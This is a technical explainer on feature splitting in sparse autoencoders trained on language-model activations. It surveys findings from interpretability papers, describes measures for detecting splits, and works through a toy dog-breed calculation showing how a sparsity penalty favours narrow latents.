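# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders: why a sparsity penalty can replace a general concept with several narrow features

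## Sparse autoencoders and the meaning of feature splitting

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as French text, a legal citation or a dog. Feature splitting, in which several directions for sub-cases replace the direction for a general concept, often appears when researchers enlarge the dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues named the effect in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), while studying a one-layer language model at the AI company Anthropic.

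### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers, called its activations, which later layers use in their computations. A list of n numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in n-dimensional space. The layer that Bricken and colleagues analyzed has 512 neurons, so it produces 512 numbers per token. Interpreting these numbers one neuron at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. One neuron in their model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

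The alternative is to look for concepts in directions, which may combine many neurons. An early hint came from word embeddings, which represent single words as vectors. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives roughly the vector for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) generalised the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In what they call a linear representation, every concept has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly it is present. An activation for a sentence about a labrador would then contain some amount of a "dog" direction, some amount of a direction for what sets labradors apart from other dogs, and many other directions. This hypothesis has considerable support, but some concepts may not fit it.

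A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs to represent far more concepts than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of such directions grows exponentially with n. The drawback is interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every other direction that overlaps with it.

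*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of when interference between features is tolerable. Three features have unit-length directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so any two directions have a dot product of −1/2. If only the first feature is present, with strength t, the readouts along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, the standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and recovers the feature strengths exactly. If all three features are present with equal strength, their directions cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish that activation from one with no features present. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

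Elhage and colleagues found the same tradeoff when they trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity they stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% they stored all five as a pentagon. The researchers said it was very unclear how far this carries over to large models.

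### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer holds more features than dimensions, the classical tools for decomposing data are no use, since principal component analysis and its relatives return at most n directions. An SAE returns as many as its designer likes. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder turns f back into an approximation of x:

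x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here the SAE learns the matrices W and the bias vectors b, and the function σ sets most entries of f to zero and leaves none negative. Each of the M entries of f is called a latent, and M is the width of the SAE. Each latent has one row of the encoder matrix, which determines when and how strongly it fires, and one column dᵢ of the decoder matrix, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires.

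Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Many studies of splitting don't need to train their own SAEs, because Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, published more than 400 for Google's open Gemma 2 models, with widths from about 16,000 to about a million latents.

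With more latents than dimensions, there are endlessly many ways to add up to the same x, and most of them are meaningless. Training selects among them by minimising a loss, averaged over billions of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which S(f) measures how much the latents fire and the coefficient λ sets how heavily that firing is penalized relative to reconstruction error. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) notes that, at a fixed width, one typically cannot make the code sparser without making the reconstruction worse.

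Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, suppose that each activation is a sum of a few unknown directions belonging to the model. If so, a dictionary that rebuilds activations from few directions should contain close copies of the unknown ones, which is why we might expect its features to be meaningful. Feature splitting gives some reason to doubt this inference.

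### Four ways to make the code sparse

The oldest choice for S is the L1 norm, the summed size of all latent activations. It suits gradient descent, the usual training method, because shrinking any active latent a little always lowers the penalty a little. But it also means that halving every latent's activation and doubling the length of every decoder column halves the penalty without changing x̂. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues and most others hold the decoder columns at unit length.

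The L1 penalty also makes the latents that stay active fire too weakly, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose a latent's direction matches a feature exactly, and an input contains an amount a of that feature. Training minimises (a − f)² + λf, where f is the latent's activation and λ is the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, so the activation is too low by λ/2 even though the direction is correct.

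The L0 penalty counts the active latents and ignores how strongly they fire. In the same one-latent case, firing at full strength removes an error of a² and adds a penalty of λ, so the latent should fire whenever a² exceeds λ, with no shrinkage. L0 is the more faithful measure of sparsity, but a small change to a parameter usually leaves the number of active latents unchanged, so the penalty provides no gradient for training.

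JumpReLU, designed by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, makes the L0 penalty trainable. Each latent has its own learned threshold, and the SAE sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. A latent often gets a small positive input even when its feature is absent, and a plain ReLU lets that input through. Lowering the latent's bias removes these false activations but makes the latent fire too weakly when the feature is present. A threshold removes them without that weakening. To train the thresholds, the method estimates the slope of the average loss from inputs near the threshold, where a small shift in the threshold changes the number of active latents.

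Gao and colleagues train TopK autoencoders on reconstruction error alone, without a sparsity penalty. They keep the k largest latents on each input and set all others to zero. Experimenters can therefore set the sparsity level directly by choosing k, instead of searching for a λ that produces it.

Researchers also use L0 to measure sparsity in every kind of SAE. It is the average number of latents active on one input, so a low L0 means a sparse code. All these designs limit how many latents fire at once or how strongly they fire, but none penalizes the number of latents in the dictionary.

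### Latents are not features

Early papers use "feature" both for an entry in the SAE's dictionary and for whatever the language model represents. This report follows Lieberum and colleagues, who separated the two: a latent is a part of the SAE, and a feature is a property that the studied model represents. A latent may match one feature, part of one, or none.

The distinction between latents and features matters because an SAE of width 16,000 has 16,000 latents whatever the model contains, whereas the claim that the model has a "dog" feature could be false. It is also hard to say what would make that claim true. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions. Defining a feature as any function of the input would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", while counting only what humans understand would exclude anything a network has discovered and people have not. They tentatively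 settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

A "dog latent" is a latent that fires on text or pictures about dogs, as judged by someone who looked at examples. The phrase "feature splitting" is older than the distinction between features and latents and fits it poorly, because the term describes a latent being replaced by several narrower ones. Those narrower latents may or may not correspond to anything in the model.

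### What counts as splitting

Feature splitting occurs when a wider SAE has several specific latents in place of one general latent in a narrower SAE. For example, a narrow SAE might have a latent that fires on all dogs, while a wider SAE trained on the same activations has separate latents for labradors, poodles and terriers, and none for dogs in general. Researchers train the two SAEs separately and then work out which latents correspond, so no latent is literally split.

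Papers use the term "feature splitting" a little loosely. Bricken and colleagues introduced it for the clusters of related latents that they saw grow in wider SAEs, such as latents for base64, a way of writing data as text. *A is for Absorption* (2024) defines it as one latent in a smaller SAE being replaced by two or more in a larger one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) emphasizes that no learned latent fires on every member of the family. This stricter sense is the useful one because the absence of a general latent is what needs explaining.

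*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives a formal model of feature splitting. The parent latent has direction d and fires with strength z. Each child has the same direction d, fires with strength z on its own share of the inputs, and is inactive on the rest. The shares cover all inputs without overlap, so the children's contributions add up to exactly z·d, as the parent's did. On a sentence about a poodle, for example, the "poodle" child contributes what the parent "dog" latent would have. The split leaves reconstruction error, L1 and L0 unchanged, so in this idealised case it does not affect the loss.

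Children in real dictionaries usually differ from their parent in direction as well. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how, when a "punctuation mark" latent splits into latents for question marks, periods and commas, the decoder column of each specific latent still contains the general direction, because a comma is also a punctuation mark. By the same reasoning, a "labrador" column contains the "dog" direction plus whatever is special to labradors. The reconstruction still contains the information that a labrador is a dog, but a researcher no longer has a single latent for dogs in general to monitor or switch off.

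Splitting is only a tendency, and real dictionaries need not be as neat as the breed illustration. A general latent sometimes remains alongside the narrower ones. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) shows dog-related latents from an SAE for a model that handles both images and text, including one for dogs in general, one for dogs with their tongues out, one for pugs and one for pomeranians.

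Three other effects are easy to confuse with splitting. In feature absorption, the "dog" latent stays in the dictionary but does not fire on labradors, because the "labrador" latent fires instead. In feature composition, one latent represents a combination of concepts that also occur separately, such as "blue square". And sometimes a wider dictionary adds a latent for a feature that the narrow one did not represent at all, without losing any general latent.

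Some splits are useful. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) considers splitting desirable when it introduces a new conceptual distinction, but wasteful when it produces dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts. Which splits are desirable depends on the purpose. *A is for Absorption* points out that, for some tasks, separate latents for upper-case and lower-case "L" are more useful than a single latent for both.

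### Why room in the dictionary does not save the general latent

A narrow dictionary has "dog" and no breeds because it has few entries, and a general entry applies to more inputs. Bricken and colleagues based their interpretation on this scarcity. They conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that an unlimited dictionary would return, and that a small dictionary represents the same features with less specific entries. This explains why "labrador" appears as the width grows, but not why "dog" disappears, since an SAE with 131,072 latents could hold both the general latent and one for every breed using only one more entry.

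The evidence also goes against the idea that SAEs drop general latents to free up capacity. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports experiments on a task in which a language model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The SAEs spread a single binary attribute, concerning position, over ten or more latents that could in principle have represented other attributes. These latents fired on small, mostly separate sets of examples with no clear meaning. Overfitting cannot fully explain this result, because SAEs trained from different random starting points, or on different data, produced latents that resembled one another more than chance would predict.

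Lieberum and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in practice. At a given sparsity, wider SAEs reconstruct activations better, but splitting suggests that some of the added width goes to finer versions of features the dictionary already had. They thought it plausible that the sparsity penalty caused the splitting, and left open whether splitting makes SAEs more or less useful.

The form of the loss makes their suspicion reasonable. The loss has no term for the width M, so a "dog" latent adds to the penalty only when it fires. On a sentence about a labrador, firing it would increase the penalty for a direction that the "labrador" latent can already supply. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE that may use only one latent per input reconstructs everything perfectly by having a separate latent for every possible activation. Its code is as sparse as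 possible and, in their words, "completely structure-less and uninteresting". No trained SAE is anywhere near that limit, but *A is for Absorption* finds splitting more often in sparser SAEs, as one would expect if the main constraint is how many latents may fire rather than how many the dictionary can hold.

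## What splitting looks like and how it is measured

Bricken and colleagues discovered splitting by comparing dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents trained on the same activations. The activations came from the model's MLP, the block of a transformer layer that contains its neurons. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64 text, the next had three, and the largest had many more.

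### One base64 latent becomes three

Base64 strings consist of letters, digits and a few symbols. In the 512-latent dictionary, one latent seemed to fire on every token of these strings. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, three latents together covered about the same tokens, but each fired on only some of them, and it wasn't obvious why there should be three.

One latent responded more to letters and another more to digits. To see whether this difference affected the model's predictions, Bricken and colleagues looked at how much each latent raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. The two latents raised the scores of largely the same tokens, except that the digit latent raised the scores of digits much less. This is because the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, joins neighbouring digits, so "89" inside a base64 string becomes one token rather than two. The token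 after a digit token therefore can't be more digits, even in a random string.

The third latent fired in no obvious pattern. The first clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The researchers then decoded the passages on which each latent fired most strongly. The third latent's passages contained stretches that decode to ASCII text (ordinary letters, digits and punctuation), while none of the top passages for the other two did. The researchers had not been looking for a distinction between kinds of base64 and were surprised to find one in the model.

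### "The" in mathematical prose

The smallest dictionary also had a latent that fired most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose and increased the probability that the next word would be a generic mathematical noun, such as "denominator", "remainder" or "theorem". The 16,384-latent dictionary had narrower versions of this latent. One for machine-learning text increased the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology increased it for "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory increased it for "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The wider dictionaries also had separate latents for "the" and "a", which tend to precede slightly different noun phrases.

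These predictions are some evidence that the splits follow distinctions in the model, because the SAE's training did not use the model's predictions. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because activations on machine-learning text already contain whatever makes "dataset" a likely next word. A latent whose direction is roughly an average of those activations would favour "dataset" even if the model had no separate feature for "the" in machine-learning papers. The same doubt applies to the context-specific variants of an apostrophe latent. Shi and colleagues recount that Cunningham and colleagues interpreted these variants as finer units with a single meaning each.

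Splitting also helped to explain some latents that had looked like mistakes. In narrow dictionaries, many latents fired on every occurrence of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word, and on nothing else. These seemed out of place in an MLP because a model can learn which token usually follows "P" without one. In wider dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many "P" latents, each for different contexts and with different effects on the next token. They concluded that the model had several "P" features and that the narrow dictionary had been too coarse to separate them.

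### Clusters without a family tree

Bricken and colleagues also plotted the decoder directions of all three dictionaries on one map using UMAP, which reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions while keeping neighbouring points together where possible. The base64 latents formed a tight cluster, as did the latents for Arabic script. The researchers attribute this to latents that fire on similar inputs having similar effects on the model's output. For example, any latent that fires on full stops should make a space and a capital letter more likely to come next, whatever context it specialises in.

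Bricken and colleagues drew links between related mathematics and physics latents at the three widths and found that latents could both split and merge from one width to the next. One refined latent could therefore have links to several coarser ones, unlike in the family tree suggested by the dog-breed illustration, where every narrow concept descends from one general one. Latents in the wider dictionaries were still generally more specific.

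Splitting departs from the tree in a second way: a latent in the wide dictionary can fire where its supposed parent doesn't. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* examines a latent with several unrelated meanings in a dictionary of about 4,000 latents. A question about Autobots, characters in the Transformers films, activated both this latent and one for the Transformers franchise in a dictionary of about 131,000. The wider dictionary also had a related latent for "change", but many of the inputs that activated it did not activate the smaller dictionary's latent. The "change" latent is related to that latent in direction but is not one of its sub-cases.

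### Larger models and other data

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked for the same effects in Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized production model and far more complex than a one-layer model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on activations from halfway through the model, using the same sparsity coefficient for each. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest SAE split into two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

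Templeton and colleagues identified such families by looking for latents with similar directions and related meanings. Neither criterion shows whether any of the eleven latents still fires on San Francisco in general. The example is therefore stronger evidence that wider dictionaries draw finer distinctions than it is that they lose the general concept. The two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents with no related latent in the smallest SAE, so this group reflects new coverage rather than splitting.

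Templeton and colleagues' data also suggest that a narrow concept is more likely to get its own latent if it occurs often in text. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they compared how often each name occurs with whether the SAE had a latent for it. A concept became more than 50% likely to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents that ever fired. In the largest SAE, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents did. By this rule, an SAE needs about a billion working latents before it is likely to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Common sub-cases should therefore split off first as width grows. Even a wide SAE can lack latents for some members of a family. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

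Splitting also appears in data other than a language model's neuron activity. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on embeddings of about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer-science abstracts. Each embedding is a vector that summarises a whole abstract. Latents in the larger SAEs covered sub-topics of latents in the smaller ones. The main SAEs had 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, with 16, 32 and 64 active at a time, respectively, so differences between them reflect sparsity as well as width. They also found groups of one broad latent and several narrower ones within the same SAE, which they call feature families.

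*DB-KSVD* (2025) gives an example from image data that is close to the dog breeds. It uses a classical dictionary-learning algorithm, K-SVD, in place of an SAE, and represents each image with 32 dictionary entries. For a picture of a cocker spaniel, the five most active entries were automatically labeled as chocolate labradors, a group of dogs, relaxed dogs in comfortable settings, black puppies and Scottish terriers. None was labeled simply "dog" or "cocker spaniel". One picture and one dictionary cannot show that an earlier "dog" entry split, but the pattern suggests that methods other than SAEs also favor narrow entries.

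Latents with similar descriptions did not necessarily split from one general latent. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tests a group of coffee latents. If they had come from a split, some words should activate one latent but not the others. For each latent, the experimenters chose ten words that fit only its description. Every latent fired on every set of words, and none responded significantly more to its own set, so only their descriptions suggested a split.

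### Comparing decoder directions

The coffee test took careful work on a handful of latents. To search for splits among thousands or millions, researchers need a number they can compute for every pair of latents. The measure that takes the least computation is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and it equals the dot product if both decoder columns have unit length. O'Neill and colleagues computed it for every pair of latents from two SAEs, then linked each latent in the larger SAE to its nearest neighbour in the smaller one.

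A simple example shows what cosines to expect between columns. Suppose a "labrador" column contains equal amounts of the "dog" direction and a perpendicular direction for labrador-specific detail. Its cosine with the "dog" column is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A "poodle" column built the same way, with its breed detail perpendicular to both of those directions, has a cosine of 0.5 with the "labrador" column. If the breed detail in a column is three times as strong as the "dog" part, the column's cosine with "dog" falls to 1/√10, or about 0.32.

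Even 0.32 is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, gives a baseline for chance similarity. For F random directions in D dimensions, the probability that any pair has a cosine above √(12 ln F / D) is about 2/F. With 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions, that bound is about 0.17. In a simulation of this size, the largest cosine was 0.09, and with 131,072 directions it was 0.10. *Llama Scope* examined 36 latents as a group, and even the least similar pair had a cosine of 0.28.

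Decoder similarity has several limitations. The first is that nearest-neighbour matching links every latent to one in the smaller dictionary, even when that dictionary doesn't cover the latent's concept, so a link is weak evidence that two latents are related unless their similarity is high. One-to-one matching avoids linking many latents to the same neighbour, but it makes splits harder to see because it can pair a parent with only one of its children.

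A more basic limitation is that a latent's decoder direction doesn't show when the latent fires. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves that decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when the reconstruction is perfect. In one example, two latents have a decoder similarity of 1 but never fire together, because one fires only when the underlying feature is weak and the other only when it is strong. In another, two latents with perpendicular directions always fire together at equal strength. In real SAEs, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matches Gemma Scope latents one to one with those of another SAE, first by decoder direction and then by encoder direction. Most latents with high decoder similarity also had high encoder similarity, but for a smaller group the two methods picked different partners.

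Similar directions also don't guarantee similar effects on the model. For example, suppose two latents have directions u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. The cosine similarity of the two directions is about 0.98, but if the later layers respond only to v, the latents push the output in opposite directions.

Splitting can also distort measurements made for other purposes. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) scores each latent separately by how its direction interacts with the weights of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Fewer latents passed its tests in Llama-3.1-8B than in the Gemma 2 models. One proposed reason is that the Llama SAE was twice as wide as the one for Gemma-2-9B, with 32,768 latents against 16,384. If several narrow latents together supply a direction that a single latent could,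 each produces only part of the effect and scores lower. This is a hypothesis, and the models also differ in other ways.

### Comparing when latents fire

Activation similarity uses the other half of the latent. Researchers run the same text through both SAEs and record how strongly latent j and latent k fire on each token, written h_j and h_k. The similarity is the cosine between these two long lists:

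ρ(j, k) = E[h_j h_k] / √(E[h_j²] · E[h_k²])

Here E is the average over tokens. Activations are never negative, so ρ ranges from 0, for latents that never fire together, to 1, for latents whose activations are proportional on every token.

One might expect a parent and its child to score high on this measure, but the score depends on how many children there are. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* works this out for its idealised split, where each child copies the parent on its own share of the inputs only. Let m be the parent's energy, meaning the average of its squared activation, and let mᵢ be the part of that energy that falls on child i's share. On that share the parent and the child have equal activations, so the average of their product is mᵢ. Elsewhere the product is zero. The child's own energy is also mᵢ, which gives:

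ρ(parent, child i) = mᵢ / √(m · mᵢ) = √(mᵢ/m)

With two equal children, each child's similarity to the parent is √(1/2), or about 0.71. With sixteen, each has 1/16 of the parent's energy and a similarity of 0.25. A researcher who counts two latents as related when their similarity exceeds 0.4 would find no relatives of the parent, even though the sixteen children together reproduce it perfectly. A child needs more than 16% of the parent's energy to pass that threshold, so the researcher would miss any even split into seven or more. If the eleven San Francisco latents were an ideal, even split, each would have a similarity of about 0.30 with the original.

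Bricken and colleagues had avoided this problem with a mask. For each pair of latents, they computed the cosine similarity once using only the tokens where the first latent fires and once using only the tokens where the second fires, and kept the larger value. In the ideal split, the parent and child are identical on the child's tokens, so the masked similarity is 1 however small the child's share. On the parent's tokens, it would still be 0.25 for sixteen children, so the calculation needs both sets of tokens. Real children don't fire at exactly the same strength as their parent, so they score below 1. Bricken and colleagues linked two latents when the value exceeded about 0.4. They chose this threshold to keep the graph small enough to read while still showing some of the richness of the splitting, and did not test whether it separates related from unrelated latents.

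Masked similarity measures whether one latent's tokens fall inside another's, which can happen even when the two latents don't represent a general concept and its sub-case. Suppose one latent fires at a steady strength on all English text. Nearly every English sentence about a dog would activate both it and the "dog" latent, so their masked similarity could be close to 1, although "dog" is not a sub-case of "English text". Comparing decoder directions would probably distinguish the two, which is a reason to use both measures. A graph of links can also miss related latents that a person would notice. Bricken and colleagues found the family of "P" latents by inspecting them by hand.

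Activation similarity also doesn't measure how a latent affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues compared latents from two separately trained models and found a pair whose activations had a correlation of 0.98, while their effects on next-token scores were negatively correlated. Both latents fired on abbreviations of the journal name *PLOS ONE* and strongly favoured the full stop that follows. Their effects differed on tokens that were unlikely to come next anyway, so the raw comparison of effects was misleading in this case. When they weighted effects by the tokens that actually came next, the two kinds of similarity mostly agreed. This result comes from a one-layer model, where a latent's effect on the output is unusually direct.

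### Accounting for the whole family

When a parent latent splits into many children, each child covers little of the parent, so pairwise similarity is low. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* therefore compares whole dictionaries using optimal transport, which finds how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement (amount times distance). Each latent's share of its dictionary's total energy is like a pile of sand. The method moves the first SAE's piles onto the second's, and two latents are farther apart when their activations are less similar.

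In the ideal split, child i receives a fraction mᵢ/m of the parent's pile, and these fractions add up to 1. With sixteen equal children, each receives one sixteenth, and the plan accounts for all of the parent even though no single similarity exceeds 0.25. The fractions also depend on which latent one starts from. In an experiment on a small model trained on children's stories, two latents responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan moved almost 99% of the first latent's energy to the second, but the energy moved made up only about 55% of the second latent's total.

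The formula for the fractions assumes that the parent and its children are isolated from the rest of the dictionary. In a full dictionary, all latents are matched together, so some of the parent's share may go to other latents. The paper's experiments compare SAEs of equal width trained from different random initializations, so they do not test the formula on a known split between a narrow and a wide dictionary. The results also vary with the text used. For the children's-story model, the average difference between SAEs was about 2.6% larger on stories about families than on stories about animals. A large transported fraction shows that two latents fire alike on the chosen documents, which does not establish that they mean the same thing or affect the model in the same way.

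### Testing for a split with a known concept

All the measures so far compare two latents without identifying what either represents. *A is for Absorption* starts from a concept with known right answers, the first letter of a word. The experiments prompt the model Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a token and record its activations at that token. The test then checks for a split inside a single SAE.

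It relies on a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a set of numbers whether a concept is present. The researchers first train a probe on the SAE's latents, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and rank the latents by the size of their weights. They then train an ordinary probe, called a k-sparse probe, on only the top k latents. Its F1 score combines precision, the fraction of flagged words that start with the letter, and recall, the fraction of words starting with the letter that the probe flags. They train and score a k-sparse probe for each k from 1 to 15. If going from k to k + 1 raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count the additional latent as part of a split.

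For example, in a Gemma Scope SAE for the model's first layer, with about 16,000 latents and an average of 105 active, one latent fires on tokens starting with lower-case "l" and another on tokens starting with upper-case "L". Neither alone identifies all words that start with the letter, so F1 jumps when the probe can use both. For "N", adding a second latent makes little difference. The researchers chose the 0.03 threshold after looking at such curves, in which splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. A perfectly even split into two latents would raise F1 much more, from 0.67 to 1, which suggests that the second latent usually adds a fairly small part of the concept.

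The researchers then applied the test to all the Gemma Scope SAEs of widths 16,000 and 65,000 for this type of activation. SAEs with a lower L0 had more splits per letter. The comparison used SAEs that Google had already trained, and it covered only one kind of concept.

The probe test needs a concept that someone has already labelled. It could not have revealed that a model distinguishes base64-encoded ASCII from other base64, because nobody would have known to label that distinction. Since the test examines only one dictionary, it also cannot show that a smaller dictionary had a single latent for the same concept. Two latents for "L" could mean that a general latent split, or that there never was one. F1 can also jump because an added latent covers cases missed by a general latent that still exists, which is closer to absorption than to splitting.

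Because of the threshold, the test can also miss a concept that splits into many equal latents. Suppose a concept splits evenly into n latents that never fire by mistake, and the probe flags a word whenever one of its k latents fires. Precision is then 1, recall is k/n, and F1 is 2k/(n + k). Going from one latent to two raises F1 by 4/(n + 2) − 2/(n + 1), and each later latent raises it by less. When n is 64 or more, even the first increase is below the threshold of 0.03, so the test would detect no split.

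*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives splitting a precise geometric definition that doesn't use labels or an F1 threshold. For a feature that occupies several dimensions instead of a single direction, the definition is based on how many decoder directions an SAE needs to reconstruct the feature accurately when only k latents can fire at once. If k is smaller than the number of dimensions, no small set of directions can reconstruct the feature accurately, so the SAE has to spread it over many latents. However, applying this definition to a real model requires knowing which directions belong to the same feature.

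## Why one narrow latent costs less than a general latent plus a detail

For a small example like the dog breeds, we can work out by hand which dictionary gives an SAE the lowest loss. The inputs below are invented and the figures come from arithmetic, not from a trained SAE, so they illustrate the incentive without showing how strong it is in practice.

### Three dictionaries for three breeds

Suppose that a language model's activation for any dog is

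x = g + bᵢ

where g is a "dog" direction and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are directions for what is special to labradors, poodles and terriers. All four are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and the breeds are equally common. Every input then has a squared length of 2. The calculation ignores shrinkage. It also ignores the decoder bias, which could supply g at no cost if every input were a dog, but not in ordinary text, where few are.

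A dictionary with a single latent has to use one direction for all three breeds. The best choice is the average of the three inputs, g + (b₁ + b₂ + b₃)/3, which is mostly "dog" with a little of each breed. When this direction is scaled to unit length, every input has an activation of 1.155 and a squared error of 2 − 1.155², or 0.667.

A person would probably choose a larger dictionary, with a "dog" latent along g and another latent along each bᵢ. For a labrador input, the "dog" and "labrador" latents both fire with strength 1, and the reconstruction is perfect.

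The last dictionary has three breed latents and no "dog" latent. The three point along g + b₁, g + b₂ and g + b₃, so each combines the general direction with one breed's detail. When the input is a labrador, only the labrador latent fires, with strength √2, and the reconstruction is again perfect.

| Dictionary | Latents | Squared error | L1 | L0 | Loss at λ = 0.1, L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
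| Dog only | 1 | 0.667 | 1.155 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Dog plus breed | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Breeds only | 3 | 0 | 1.414 | 1 | 0.14 |

The loss falls from 0.78 to 0.20 entirely because reconstruction improves, since the penalty rises. It then falls to 0.14 entirely because the penalty is smaller. At λ = 0 the two larger dictionaries have the same loss, and at any positive λ breeds only has the lower loss. Putting shrinkage back lowers each loss by 0.0025 per active latent, which leaves the order unchanged.

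An ordinary encoder can produce the breeds-only code. If the labrador latent's encoder row is √2·b₁, the latent fires at √2 on labradors and at 0 on poodles and terriers. It detects only the labrador-specific component, while its decoder column combines the "labrador" and "dog" directions.

Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, which would not reveal this problem. An SAE with only breed latents looks better on the plot than one with a dog latent plus breed latents, because it has the same error and half the L0. The post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* describes a worse case in a toy model with known features, where an SAE whose latents have almost no relation to the true features still looks better on the plot than one whose latents match them.

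### The separate effects of width and the penalty

Width matters because it determines how much detail the dictionary can hold. With two latents, one can represent labradors and the other the average of poodles and terriers, for an average loss of 0.46. Even at this width, no latent represents all dogs. With three latents, one for each breed, the loss falls to 0.14. Adding a fourth "dog" latent along g would not lower the loss further, because it would never fire. The dictionary with only breed latents would therefore still be better if the loss also penalized each latent in the dictionary.

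A real dictionary has a limited number of latents to divide between the dog family and everything else the model represents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows how to separate the loss into one term per feature, where a feature may occupy several dimensions. Each term is the feature's frequency multiplied by the lowest loss achievable with its share of the latents. The separation is exact only if every latent serves a single feature and different features occupy perpendicular parts of the space.

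For the dogs, then, the third latent lowers the average loss by 0.32 (the fall from 0.46 to 0.14) times the frequency of dogs. If one input in 10,000 is a dog, that is about 0.00003. An SAE with few latents would lower its loss more by using that latent for a more common family, and a wide enough SAE would have latents for both. This fits Templeton and colleagues' finding that common concepts are more likely to have their own latents.

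Once the dictionary has room for every detail, only the penalty separates dog plus breed from breeds only.

### The triangle inequality

The saving doesn't depend on the particular numbers in the example. With decoder columns of unit length, and again leaving out the bias, the triangle inequality gives for any exact reconstruction

‖x‖ = ‖f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …‖ ≤ f₁ + f₂ + …

The right-hand side is the L1 norm. Each active latent is like one leg of a walk from the origin to x, with direction dᵢ and length fᵢ, and the walk can't be shorter than the straight line. Using a dog latent plus a breed latent takes two legs at right angles, with a total length of 2, while using only a breed latent takes one straight leg of length √2. The two sides are equal only when every active latent points along x, so the least possible penalty requires a latent that points in the exact direction of that input.

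*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) uses the same reasoning to examine where splitting ends. If two latents with different directions fire on one input and the dictionary has spare latents, a single latent aligned with the input can reconstruct it equally well with less activation. Repeating this replacement leads to a latent for every input, the extreme case that Gao and colleagues describe. Dorrell also derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, and these rule out a latent that fires only when another latent does.

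*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* describes an idealised split in which the children share the parent's direction exactly and only one fires at a time. The walk is the same length with or without this split, so the penalty is the same too.

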